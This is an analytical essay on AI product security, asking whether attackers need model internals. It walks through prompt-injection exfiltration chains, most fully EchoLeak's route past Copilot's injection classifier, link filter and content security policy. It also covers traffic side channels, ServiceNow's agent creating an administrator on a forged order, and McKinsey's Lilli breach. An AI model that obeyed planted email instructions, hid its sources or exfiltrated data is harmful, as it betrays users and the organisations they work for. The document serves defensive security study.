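# Do attackers need a model's internals to exploit AI systems, or is application-security knowledge enough?

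## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people use one inside a product such as a chatbot, a coding tool or an assistant attached to a mailbox. People attack these products much as they attack other software, usually to steal data or to make the product do something its owner didn't intend. Academic research has concentrated on sophisticated attacks, many of which require full access to the model and a lot of mathematics. The opposing view is that an attacker can ignore the model's internals, that ordinary knowledge of application security is enough to break an AI product, and that companies should therefore fix the software around the model first.

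Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products before outsiders do, agrees with at least the first part of that claim. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) endorse the slogan that real attackers do not compute gradients, and report that basic techniques often worked as well as mathematical ones.

### The parts of an email assistant

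Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. The assistant works from the incoming messages, which anyone who knows the address can send. Retrieval software selects some of them, perhaps the ten latest or those that best match the question, and pastes their text into a prompt with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model responds with text, which may be a summary or a request to use a tool, such as one that searches, sends or deletes mail. The application then displays the answer, often in a browser that makes links clickable and loads images. Both the tools and the display can connect to other people's computers over the network.

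Everything in that description apart from the model is the application layer. The model has no direct contact with the mailbox. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 63 email assistants, describes a middle layer of ordinary code that carries out the tool calls the model writes, within the permissions the user has granted. An assistant that acts through tools is an agent. Its next action depends on the developer's instructions, the user's request, the retrieved mail and the list of available tools. Of these inputs, a stranger controls only some of the retrieved mail.

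The stranger's message must get through several steps to do harm. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) lists four: the retrieval software must pick up the message, the message must get past any filters, the model must call a tool, and the call must contain the right details, such as the attacker's address. Many attempts fail at one of these steps. For *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues ran a public contest in which 839 participants wrote 208,095 distinct attack prompts against a simulated email assistant. About 29,000 of these triggered the tool, and only about 3,000 did so without a defence catching them.

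### What an attacker might know

Application security is knowledge of how ordinary software fails, including which inputs a server trusts, when a browser contacts another site, and what a program has permission to do. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, separates general weaknesses found in AI products from those specific to AI technology. Its category *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* covers flaws that occur just as readily in products without AI, and a competent web tester already knows these even without having used a chatbot.

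Knowledge of model behaviour is different in that an attacker gains it by sending a model text, seeing what happens and changing the wording. In the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, the application surrounding the models was the same, but direct commands worked on Microsoft's small model Phi-3, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini required text that seemed to belong to the task in hand. A participant could not have learned about that difference from a manual on web servers or from anything they could look up about the models' weights.

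A model's internals are its weights, architecture, activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and gradients. A gradient measures how much each small change to an input would affect the output. A gradient-based attack uses gradients to search for an input that produces the output the attacker wants.

The name of an attack doesn't show what knowledge the attacker needed. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, tabulate what published attacks assumed about the attacker. For prompt injection, the assumed access ranges from typing an input, or planting text where the system will look it up, to seeing the model's internal information. Even the same malicious email could come from someone who calculated the wording, someone who found it by trial and error, or someone who copied it from a website without understanding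 it. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which proposes a filter for email assistants, assumes an attacker who cannot see the weights or the application's design but can use every publicly known injection technique.

### Levels of access

What an attacker knows depends partly on what the system lets the attacker see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which broke twelve published defences, defines three levels of access.

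| Level | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| White-box | Read the architecture and all the weights, watch the internal states, and compute the gradient of any internal or output value |
| Black-box with scores | Send any input and see the numerical score the model gives each possible output, with no view of weights or gradients |
| Black-box, text only | Send any input and see the finished text, and nothing else |

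Scores show an attacker whether a failed attempt came closer to working. If the last change raised the probability of the wanted word from one in a million to one in a thousand, the attacker knows it helped, even though the model still refuses. With only the text, the attacker would see the same refusal both times.

An attacker who writes to someone else's assistant has less access than any of these levels provides, because the assistant's summary appears only on the victim's screen. Participants in the *LLMail-Inject* contest could not see the model's answers either, but the organisers told them which steps each attempt had passed and did not penalise failures. Real attackers get no such help from the victim, but they can open their own account with the same product and practise on their own mailbox, which gives them text-only access to something very close to the target.

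### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. Suppose a developer tells an email assistant to write summaries in plain prose. If the user tells it to disregard the developer and answer in rhyme, and it does, that is direct prompt injection. If it rhymes because a newsletter in the user's inbox asks for rhyme in white text on a white background, the injection is indirect, because the instruction came from content the model was processing for someone else. A rhyming summary is harmless, but the same mechanism can be used to steal data if the hidden text asks the assistant to forward a document. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, worked through an email of this kind.

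Nasr and colleagues use "jailbreak" for attacks in which a user works against the model's designer, typically to obtain harmful information, and "prompt injection" for attacks in which a third party works against the user. Other writers let the terms overlap. For an email assistant, the relevant attacker is nearly always a third party.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model obeys instructions in a newsletter by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a careless application passes it to the database as if the developer had written it. Developers can prevent this by sending the visitor's text separately, as a parameter, which the database engine will never execute. A language model has no separate input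 for data. It receives instructions and data as one run of text and only predicts what comes next.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in a tag showing whether it came from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some tags more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much of this marking survives inside the model. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activations which tag a passage had carried. Since the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening, all of it wrapped in the user tag. Despite that tag, the classifier gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the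 model's reasoning and a probability of 2% of being user text.

The same measurement predicted real failures. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the speaker to 70% where it measured the most. The researchers needed the model's activations to discover this, but an attacker can exploit it just by writing in the right voice.

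### Terms from web security

The remaining vocabulary is older than language models. Exfiltration means moving private data out to a place the attacker can read.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker chose. Because the request comes from inside the organisation, it may reach machines that a firewall hides from the public. MITRE's catalogue entry for the flaw, *CWE-918*, lists it as often prevalent in AI products.

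The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* explains that the rule still lets a page embed images from other sites. This matters for AI products because a browser that requests an image also sends the image's server whatever someone has written into the image's address.

A content security policy, or CSP, lists the domains from which a browser may load a web page's images, scripts and other content. W3C's draft standard, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), recommends it as a second layer of defense behind careful handling of input and output.

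That careful handling includes output sanitisation, which means removing or disabling dangerous links and markup before the application displays a text. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), guidance from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, advises developers to treat the model like any other user, and so to check its output before passing it on.

### Three claims in one

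The view described at the start bundles together three claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

1. The internals claim: attackers do not need a model's internals to exploit AI products.
2. The sufficiency claim: application-security knowledge is enough.
3. The priority claim: defenders should therefore put the application first.

Supporters of the claim that attackers don't need a model's internals have to show only that attackers can reach their usual goals, such as stealing data or taking unauthorised actions, without looking inside the model. A single counterexample would disprove the stronger claim that no attack ever benefits from gradients.

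Even if attackers can do without a model's internals, it does not follow that application-security knowledge is enough, because they may still need to know how models behave. Experiments by Wu and colleagues show how much that knowledge can matter. Their attacker knows the victim's email address and has no access to the model, the application or the account. Stock injection templates, which openly tell the assistant to do something else, succeeded in between 4.58% and 8.13% of attempts. When the researchers instead wrote emails that imitated fault notices from the mail system, so that the action they wanted looked like routine maintenance, 353 of 480 attempts (73.54%) succeeded. Neither method used internals. The forged notices drew on knowledge of email protocols, which any mail administrator has, so understanding models does not explain all of the improvement. But the administrator would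 also have to guess that a model treats a fault notice inside a message as a fact about the mailbox, which ordinary mail software does not do. David C has found in conversation that many colleagues experienced in web security also misunderstand this kind of attack. They assume that prompt injection is another form of SQL injection, and so expect a fix that does not exist.

Another reason sufficiency doesn't establish priority is that the best place for a repair depends on what each repair costs and how many attacks it stops, not on what the attacker had to know. Suppose the sufficiency claim were true, and attackers knew web security thoroughly but could do no more with the model than paste in a stock template. A well-trained model already resists such attackers. Wu and colleagues attribute the templates' low success to the developer's instructions and the model's safety training, so more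 training might be worth the money against these attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues, though sceptical that attackers need gradients, expect better defences to require work on both the system and the model.

Current risk rankings and research coverage do not settle the question. OWASP's list of August 2026 puts prompt injection first for the third year running, although recorded incidents are fairly few, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes. Improper output handling comes tenth and last, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. But a high rank does not mean a risk should be fixed first, because it may be one that nobody can remove. Research is also uneven. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers and found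 that 66% covered attacks through the model's inputs, while 4.7% covered the misuse of tools and code. They consider this a poor match for the real danger.

The priority claim could also be right while the sufficiency claim is wrong. David C recommends fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do because, he says, the model's confusion has no complete remedy. The forged fault notices, for example, succeeded because of how models behave, and most general-purpose defences against prompt injection failed to stop them. A prototype that Wu and colleagues built did block them, by checking the real state of the mailbox before the assistant acts. None of the existing assistants performed that check.

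## Flaws in AI products that involve no manipulation of the model

The forged fault notices worked only because they deceived a model. Other attacks on AI products need no such deception because they exploit flaws in the software that opens files, sends text over the network, verifies callers' identities or accesses the database. Microsoft's red team found one such flaw in an application that processed video.

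### A video file that sends a server to internal addresses

The application used FFmpeg, a free program for reading and converting video. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team first scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg. It then prepared a malicious m3u8 file. An m3u8 file is a playlist, a short text that lists the addresses where the pieces of a video are stored, and a program that opens it normally fetches the pieces from those addresses. The team uploaded the file and watched the application's responses for details of machines inside the company's network.

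This is server-side request forgery, because the old version of FFmpeg let the uploaded file decide which addresses the server contacted.

The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation also protects against future flaws of this kind, since FFmpeg would have nothing to connect to. The red team found the problem in a test and reports no criminal use. Prompt injection can also lead to SSRF, but then the attacker has to get a model to request the address. This attack did not require that, and the same file would have worked against an ordinary video website with the same flaw.

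### Reading encrypted answers by their length

A chatbot's model produces its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and the service sends each token as it is produced so that the user doesn't have to wait. Encryption hides the text of these messages but not their size, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a constant. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider, can therefore work out how many characters each token has. If a service resends the whole answer so far with every new token, the eavesdropper subtracts each message's size from that of the next.

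Many different sentences fit the same list of lengths. A sentence with gaps for one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) overcame this problem by exploiting how predictable chatbots are. They trained one language model to turn the lengths at the start of an answer into a sentence, and a second to guess each later sentence using the one before. Together, the models accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's answers and revealed the topic of 53%. The user's question often leaks too, because assistants tend to repeat it.

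The eavesdropper doesn't need the chatbot's weights or the probabilities it assigns to words, but does need more than ordinary web security knowledge. The attack requires training a language model, which involves computing gradients, though only those of the attacker's own model. Knowing the target's writing style also helps a great deal. In the preprint of their paper, Weiss and colleagues report a success rate of 54.5% on opening sentences after training on ChatGPT's answers, and about 5% after training on general web text. Collecting those answers took no special access, because anyone can open an account or download published conversations.

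The leak comes from the way the service transmits its answers, so retraining the chatbot would not help. Weiss and colleagues propose three repairs. The service can add random padding to each message, which uses more bandwidth. It can send tokens in groups, which makes the display less immediate. Or it can hold back the answer until it is complete, which gives up the live display. Even grouping tokens in pairs made a difference. The attack succeeded on 17.7% of opening sentences from OpenAI's developer interface, which sent tokens in pairs, compared with 38.2% from ChatGPT in the browser. Cloudflare, which runs websites and AI models on its network, chose padding and explained its response in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*.

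### From word lengths to topics and whole conversations

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out AI conversations about a chosen topic without decrypting the traffic. They put 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the size and timing of the response packets. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97%, on a scale where 100% means finding every target conversation without a false alarm. Target conversations were often harder to identify when providers grouped tokens, but not consistently.

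McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They advise caution about this estimate, and the data cannot really support it. A test with 11,716 unrelated questions is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 conversations, and at that rate the eavesdropper would get about five false alarms for each correct catch.

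OpenAI and xAI deployed defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Microsoft's blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes the remaining risk on its Azure service as no longer practical. But the measured improvement was modest. On one Azure model, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

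*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to doubt that the problem is over. The researchers examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one. Large vendors can pad the traffic of their own websites, but most companies that build on those vendors' models can't easily change how the text streams. The attacker uses the same application as the victim, records many conversations and their traffic, and looks up those whose traffic most resembles the victim's. A language model then drafts a conversation that fits both the examples and the observed lengths. On medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation, including the user's side. The attacker must know which application the victim is using and practise on it beforehand.

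Agents' traffic can also reveal what they are working on. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. For single chats, they identified which of ten models was answering with 97.7% accuracy and which of six categories the question belonged to with 76.7% accuracy. The researchers ran small models themselves, and their classifier only had to choose from a fixed list, whereas a real eavesdropper would also encounter models and tasks outside it.

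### BodySnatcher: one secret for every customer

Large organisations use ServiceNow, a cloud platform, to run IT support and other internal processes. In October 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, reported a ServiceNow flaw that it named BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's older chatbot can take messages from outside programs such as Slack. When the company introduced AI agents, it added new connections to this system that shipped with the same secret in every customer's installation, so anyone who learned the secret could use it against all of them. A caller with the secret could impersonate any user by supplying that person's email address, without a password or a second check.

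AppOmni judged the risk from these mistakes alone to be "relatively minimal". The old chatbot followed fixed scripts for jobs such as filing a ticket. At worst, an intruder could message a human support worker in an administrator's name, but could not see the reply.

Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the flaw, then discovered that he could use the same route to reach an internal routine for starting AI agents. One example agent, which ServiceNow installed for every customer of the product, could create records in any table of the database. Posing as an administrator, Costello told the agent in plain English to create a user account and make it an administrator. The agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello couldn't see the questions, but he waited a few seconds and sent the approval anyway. He then used the platform's ordinary password reset to get into the new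 account.

Costello had to know ServiceNow very well, and found some of the necessary settings by running a script with administrator rights. The attack needed no trick wording, because the model received an order that appeared to come from an administrator and carried it out as it would have for a real administrator.

An attacker could have reached nearly everything the organisation kept on the platform. GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-12420 and classes it as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the agent's part in the flaw but not the shared secret or the missing identity check. ServiceNow repaired its cloud service within a week by changing the secret and removing the agent, and released updates for customers who run their own copy. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported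 that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that nobody had yet seen criminals use it.

### SQL injection in McKinsey's AI platform

Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal platform called Lilli to chat with a model and search the firm's research. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security startup CodeWall, describes how CodeWall's AI agent broke into Lilli on 28 February 2026, starting with only a domain name.

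The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests. Twenty-two required no login, and one of these saved users' searches to the database. Lilli's developers had taken the standard precaution against SQL injection by passing the search text as a parameter. But each request also contained field names, which the software inserted directly into the database command. Error messages repeated these names, so the agent could work out the command's structure over fifteen attempts, until it got real data back. ZAP, a widely used scanning tool, had missed the flaw.

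According to CodeWall, the database held 46.5 million chat messages in readable form and records of 57,000 user accounts. The agent also found 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. McKinsey closed the open endpoints on 2 March, a day after CodeWall wrote to it. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, a McKinsey spokesperson said an outside forensic firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true if CodeWall counted the data it could reach rather than the data it read. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, so outsiders can't check the figures. CodeWall also sells the kind of tool that found the flaw. There is no public evidence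 that criminals used the flaw.

### Counting the weaknesses

These are individual cases, and security companies choose which ones to publicise. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader view. It examines 295 security advisories from GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, that mention language models or related software and date from January 2025 to January 2026. The ten most common types of weakness were all familiar from other software.

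| Weakness | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | The program runs an attacker's text as code | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | The program rebuilds stored objects from data it should not trust | 22 |
| Command injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a command | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | The same, for commands to the operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser | 19 |
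| Path traversal | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient pattern matching | A crafted text keeps the program busy for a very long time | 14 |
| Allocation without limits | Requests can claim unlimited memory or other resources | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource use | Requests can exhaust the system | 11 |
| SQL injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a database command | 11 |

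Server-side request forgery does not make the top ten, although MITRE describes it as often prevalent in AI products.

Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. Their method makes that result likely, because the people who write advisories choose a label from MITRE's catalogue, and most of the catalogue describes ordinary software. Advisories also have no field for whether a model took part in the attack. A flaw in spacy-llm, a library for using language models in text processing, is labelled code injection, even though the attack can pass through prompt templates and text that a model has written. Two of the researchers read 100 advisories closely and judged that 18% involved prompt injection and 20% involved a model with too much freedom or too many permissions. So the table doesn't show how often the model played no part in the attack.

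The count also leaves out flaws in private platforms such as Lilli, because GitHub's database covers open-source packages. The leak through encrypted traffic is hard to record as an advisory because it comes from a way of sending text that many services share. On the other hand, the count includes some irrelevant flaws, since 35 of the 295 advisories concerned packages that had nothing to do with language models. Each advisory also counts once, no matter how often criminals exploit the flaw, if they ever do.

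### Whether these are attacks on AI at all

In a comment quoted by The Stack, Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, said of the McKinsey case, "This wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core." The same objection applies to most of the cases in this section. If these are ordinary software flaws that happen to be in AI products, attackers could unsurprisingly exploit them without a model's internals, and we can learn little from the cases about the security of AI.

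The objection seems right for the FFmpeg flaw. The application used generative AI, but nothing in the published account suggests that this made the flaw easier to exploit or the damage worse. The traffic leak is less clear. Encrypted websites also leak sizes and timings, but a chatbot sends its answer in word-sized pieces and in a predictable style, which makes the text recoverable.

With Lilli, the AI component changed what an intruder could gain. A badly protected document archive would have exposed only documents, but Lilli's database also contained millions of conversations in which consultants had discussed strategy and clients. Other AI products accumulate similar records. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes another set of unprotected databases, where logging every interaction made a familiar mistake worse. Lilli's database also stored the model's standing instructions,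 and the flaw let an intruder write to the database as well as read it. Rai considered this the neglected part of the story. According to CodeWall, an intruder could have used a single database command to change the advice the firm's consultants received, without changing the software. Nobody is known to have done so, and CodeWall did not demonstrate it on real users.

BodySnatcher provides the best evidence that an AI component can make a flaw more serious, because AppOmni assessed the same authentication flaw with and without the agent. Without the agent, an intruder could send the support desk a misleading message, but with it the intruder could take over the platform. Much of the danger came from the agent's permission to write to every table, which would make other programs dangerous too. The agent could also work out from a request in English how to create an administrator, whereas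 the older chatbot could only follow scripts, and a developer would have had to write one for that task.

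## How a single email could extract company data

In 2025 Aim Security, an AI security startup, showed that anyone able to email an employee could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack, which the company named EchoLeak, combined misleading the model with exploiting flaws that any web tester would recognise. That makes it a closer test of whether application-security knowledge is enough than the traffic leak or the break-in at McKinsey, neither of which required misleading a model.

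### The attacker's position

Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches that person's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history, and passes the relevant material to a model, which at that time was OpenAI's GPT-4.

In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe an attacker who could email an employee but had no inside access, and so could not query the organisation's Copilot, which only staff can use. The email contained only text, so there was nothing for a virus scanner to detect. The employee only had to use Copilot occasionally for normal work.

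Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the message or follow a link. The victim does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background. But the original disclosure, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), describes retrieval in response to a question, so the attacker also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email.

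### Getting Copilot to retrieve the email

Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They convert the user's question too, and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to it. Aim's researchers did not know whether Copilot worked this way, but planned as if it did. On that assumption, Copilot would retrieve an email about one subject only when somebody asked about that subject.

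They therefore wrote one long email with many sections. Each had a heading on a common office topic, such as leave or onboarding new staff, and repeated the same instructions. Once the retrieval software had split the email into passages, many different questions each had a passage that matched.

The researchers had considered a more technical method. Random misspellings and stray characters barely affect a language model's understanding of a text, but they can change its embedding a lot. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. A phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science scored higher than that. An attacker could use such alterations to spread copies of one message evenly across the possible questions, but would need to know which embedding model Copilot used,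 which Microsoft had not published. That information would have helped, but the office headings worked well enough without it, and the test itself used only the embedding model's outputs.

### Four steps past the safeguards

**The injection classifier.** Microsoft uses a classifier to screen content for prompt injection before it reaches Copilot's model. Aim's email got through because it read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. According to Ravia, good collections of real injections are scarce, and an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language, so developers have little to train a classifier on. More data may not solve the problem of emails worded like Aim's, because office workers often receive emails asking them to look something up and pass it on, and blocking all of these would block a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia considers detection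 inherently difficult, though not impossible.

Once the email was in the prompt, it directed the model to choose the most sensitive information available and put it into a web address on the attacker's server, so the attacker didn't need to know what the company's files contained.

Opening the link would have recorded the stolen data in the attacker's server log. To prevent this, Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. It writes those answers in Markdown, a notation that the application turns into formatted text. In Markdown, a link's address can appear directly after the link's text or elsewhere under a label. Microsoft's filter recognised only the first form. Using the second gave Aim a working attack, but the employee still had to click the link.

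Browsers fetch images without waiting for a click. Markdown also lets writers list an image's address separately, and the filter missed images written this way too. Copilot could produce an answer containing an image whose address included the stolen data, and the browser would try to load it as soon as the answer appeared. At this stage, the page's content security policy still blocked the request because the attacker's server was not on its list of allowed sources.

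The content security policy listed nearly thirty permitted entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services and some covering every address under a domain. Aim searched the list for a way to send data out. Because the browser expected an image, it would not run code or follow a redirect to another site, so the permitted server had to contact the attacker's server itself. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, had an address that would do this, but only for employees who had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Teams had a similar address without that condition. When the browser requested an image from Teams, the policy allowed it, and Teams then fetched the attacker's page using an address that contained the data.

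In a blog post that shares the disclosure's title, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) calls the Teams address an open redirect, meaning an address that can send the browser to any site. That can't be quite right if redirects did not work, as Ravia reports. Reddy and Gujral classify the step as server-side request forgery, which fits better, although the server was connecting to the internet rather than to a private network.

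The attack was also hard to notice. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but it left out this email because the text included a request, citing compliance reasons, that the "recipient" not refer to it. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

Anything in the model's context could leak, including the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. That would tend to include whatever the employee was working on, though it is less than everything they had permission to open.

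### What each step required

| Step | Safeguard | Why it failed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | Injection classifier | The instructions looked like a request to a person | How the model and the filter respond to wording, learned by trial |
| The answer contains an outside link | Removal of links from output | The filter missed one of Markdown's notations | Web security: output sanitisation |
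| The browser requests an image unprompted | The same filter | The same gap applied to images | Web security: when browsers load content |
| The data leaves through Teams | Content security policy | A permitted service fetched outside pages | Web security: allow-lists and server-side requests |

None of the steps required the model's weights, activations or gradients, so EchoLeak clearly supports the claim that attackers don't need a model's internals. Its evidence that application-security knowledge is enough is weaker than the count of three steps out of four suggests, because the later steps also depended on the model picking out a secret, building an address around it and writing that address in an unusual notation. Ravia regards GPT-4's ability to follow complicated instructions as critical to the attack. A web tester would have to experiment with a model to find out how much of this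 it would do.

The step that depended on the model seems to have been the easy one. Ravia describes the classifier as easily bypassed and the search through the permitted domains as tedious. Anyone who has written a phishing email could also have thought of addressing the message to the employee instead of the model. But the web flaws would have been useless to an outsider if the model had not followed the message's instructions. Even a model that followed every instruction could not have emailed the data to anyone, because Copilot could not send mail on its own, as Reddy and Gujral note.

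Nor does "ordinary" knowledge mean quick work. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot.

### How the official categories divide the attack

Reddy and Gujral divide the attack into six steps, counting the retrieval of the email and the hiding of its source separately. They match these steps to categories on two OWASP lists, the 2023 list of risks for language-model applications and the 2021 list for web applications. For example, the link that escaped the filter comes under "Insecure Output Handling" on the first list and under "Injection" and "Insecure Design" on the second. The only partial exception is the image step, which they say may have no suitable category on the web list if the browser alone makes the request and the policy blocks it.

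This mapping need not conflict with a table that assigns the first step to model behaviour and the rest to web security. OWASP's categories describe what is wrong with a product, and attackers can need different skills to exploit two flaws in the same category. In the web list, the malicious email falls under "Injection" together with SQL injection, which David C warns is a different problem. To hide the source of an answer, an attacker has to know that Copilot will accept a made-up compliance rule. Reddy and Gujral put that step under "Overreliance" and "Security Logging and Monitoring Failures", neither of which explains how to do it.

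The official vulnerability record is even less detailed. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of that record, describes the whole chain as "Ai command injection" and gives it one general weakness label, also for injection. It mentions neither the link filter nor the Teams address. Anyone who counts vulnerabilities by label, as Shifat and colleagues did for open-source packages, would record EchoLeak as a single injection flaw and miss the three web security steps.

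Ravia thinks even OWASP's categories are too broad and proposes a new one, "LLM scope violation", for cases where untrusted text leads a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argues that precise names help people build precise defences, as happened when programmers distinguished stack overflows from other memory errors. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, since models have never been able to take account of where text came from. Willison counts about a dozen products that had already leaked data through injected instructions and a web address. If so, an attacker could have learned much of this attack's design by reading about those cases.

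### Repair and severity

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until the repair was complete to publish its research, which appeared on 11 June, the same day as the official record. Gruss considered five months a very long time for such a fix, and said it was partly because it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain this new kind of flaw to them.

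Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The American standards agency NIST gave it 7.5, or high. Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over the network, without an account or any action by the user, and expose a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also judged that the flaw affected systems beyond the vulnerable component and allowed some tampering with data.

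No one is known to have used EchoLeak outside research. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and an entry that the American cybersecurity agency CISA added to the flaw's record in June 2025 lists no exploitation. This is hard for outsiders to check, because the traffic passed through Microsoft's own services and an employee would have had no reason to report anything if Copilot had left the source out of its answer.

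Aim Security has published conflicting answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Its Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, but Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no setting would have prevented the attack. A setting that actually excluded external emails would have stopped the attack at the start, but employees could no longer have asked Copilot about messages from customers or suppliers.

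### The same pattern in other email assistants

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a flaw very similar to EchoLeak. PromptArmor, a security company, planted instructions in an email that made the assistant display an image whose address submitted the user's mail to a Google form. Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from Google Docs, which shares its domain with Google's forms. A single answer from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison names the policy as the root cause and says the company has fixed the flaw. Microsoft's record lists injection as the cause of nearly the same sequence of events, so the choice of "root cause" seems to depend on which step the writer thinks the company should have secured.

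ChatGPT can also read a user's email through Connectors, a feature that links it to services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. In January 2026 the security company Radware (2026) announced a flaw in this setup, which it named ZombieAgent. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the attack begins when the user asks ChatGPT to do something with the inbox. But here the data leaves when ChatGPT opens web pages from OpenAI's servers. The user's browser is not involved, so a content security policy would not stop the attack.

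OpenAI had already closed one version of this route. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* covers the earlier flaw, which Radware also found. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so the model could open links only as received and could not attach stolen data to them.

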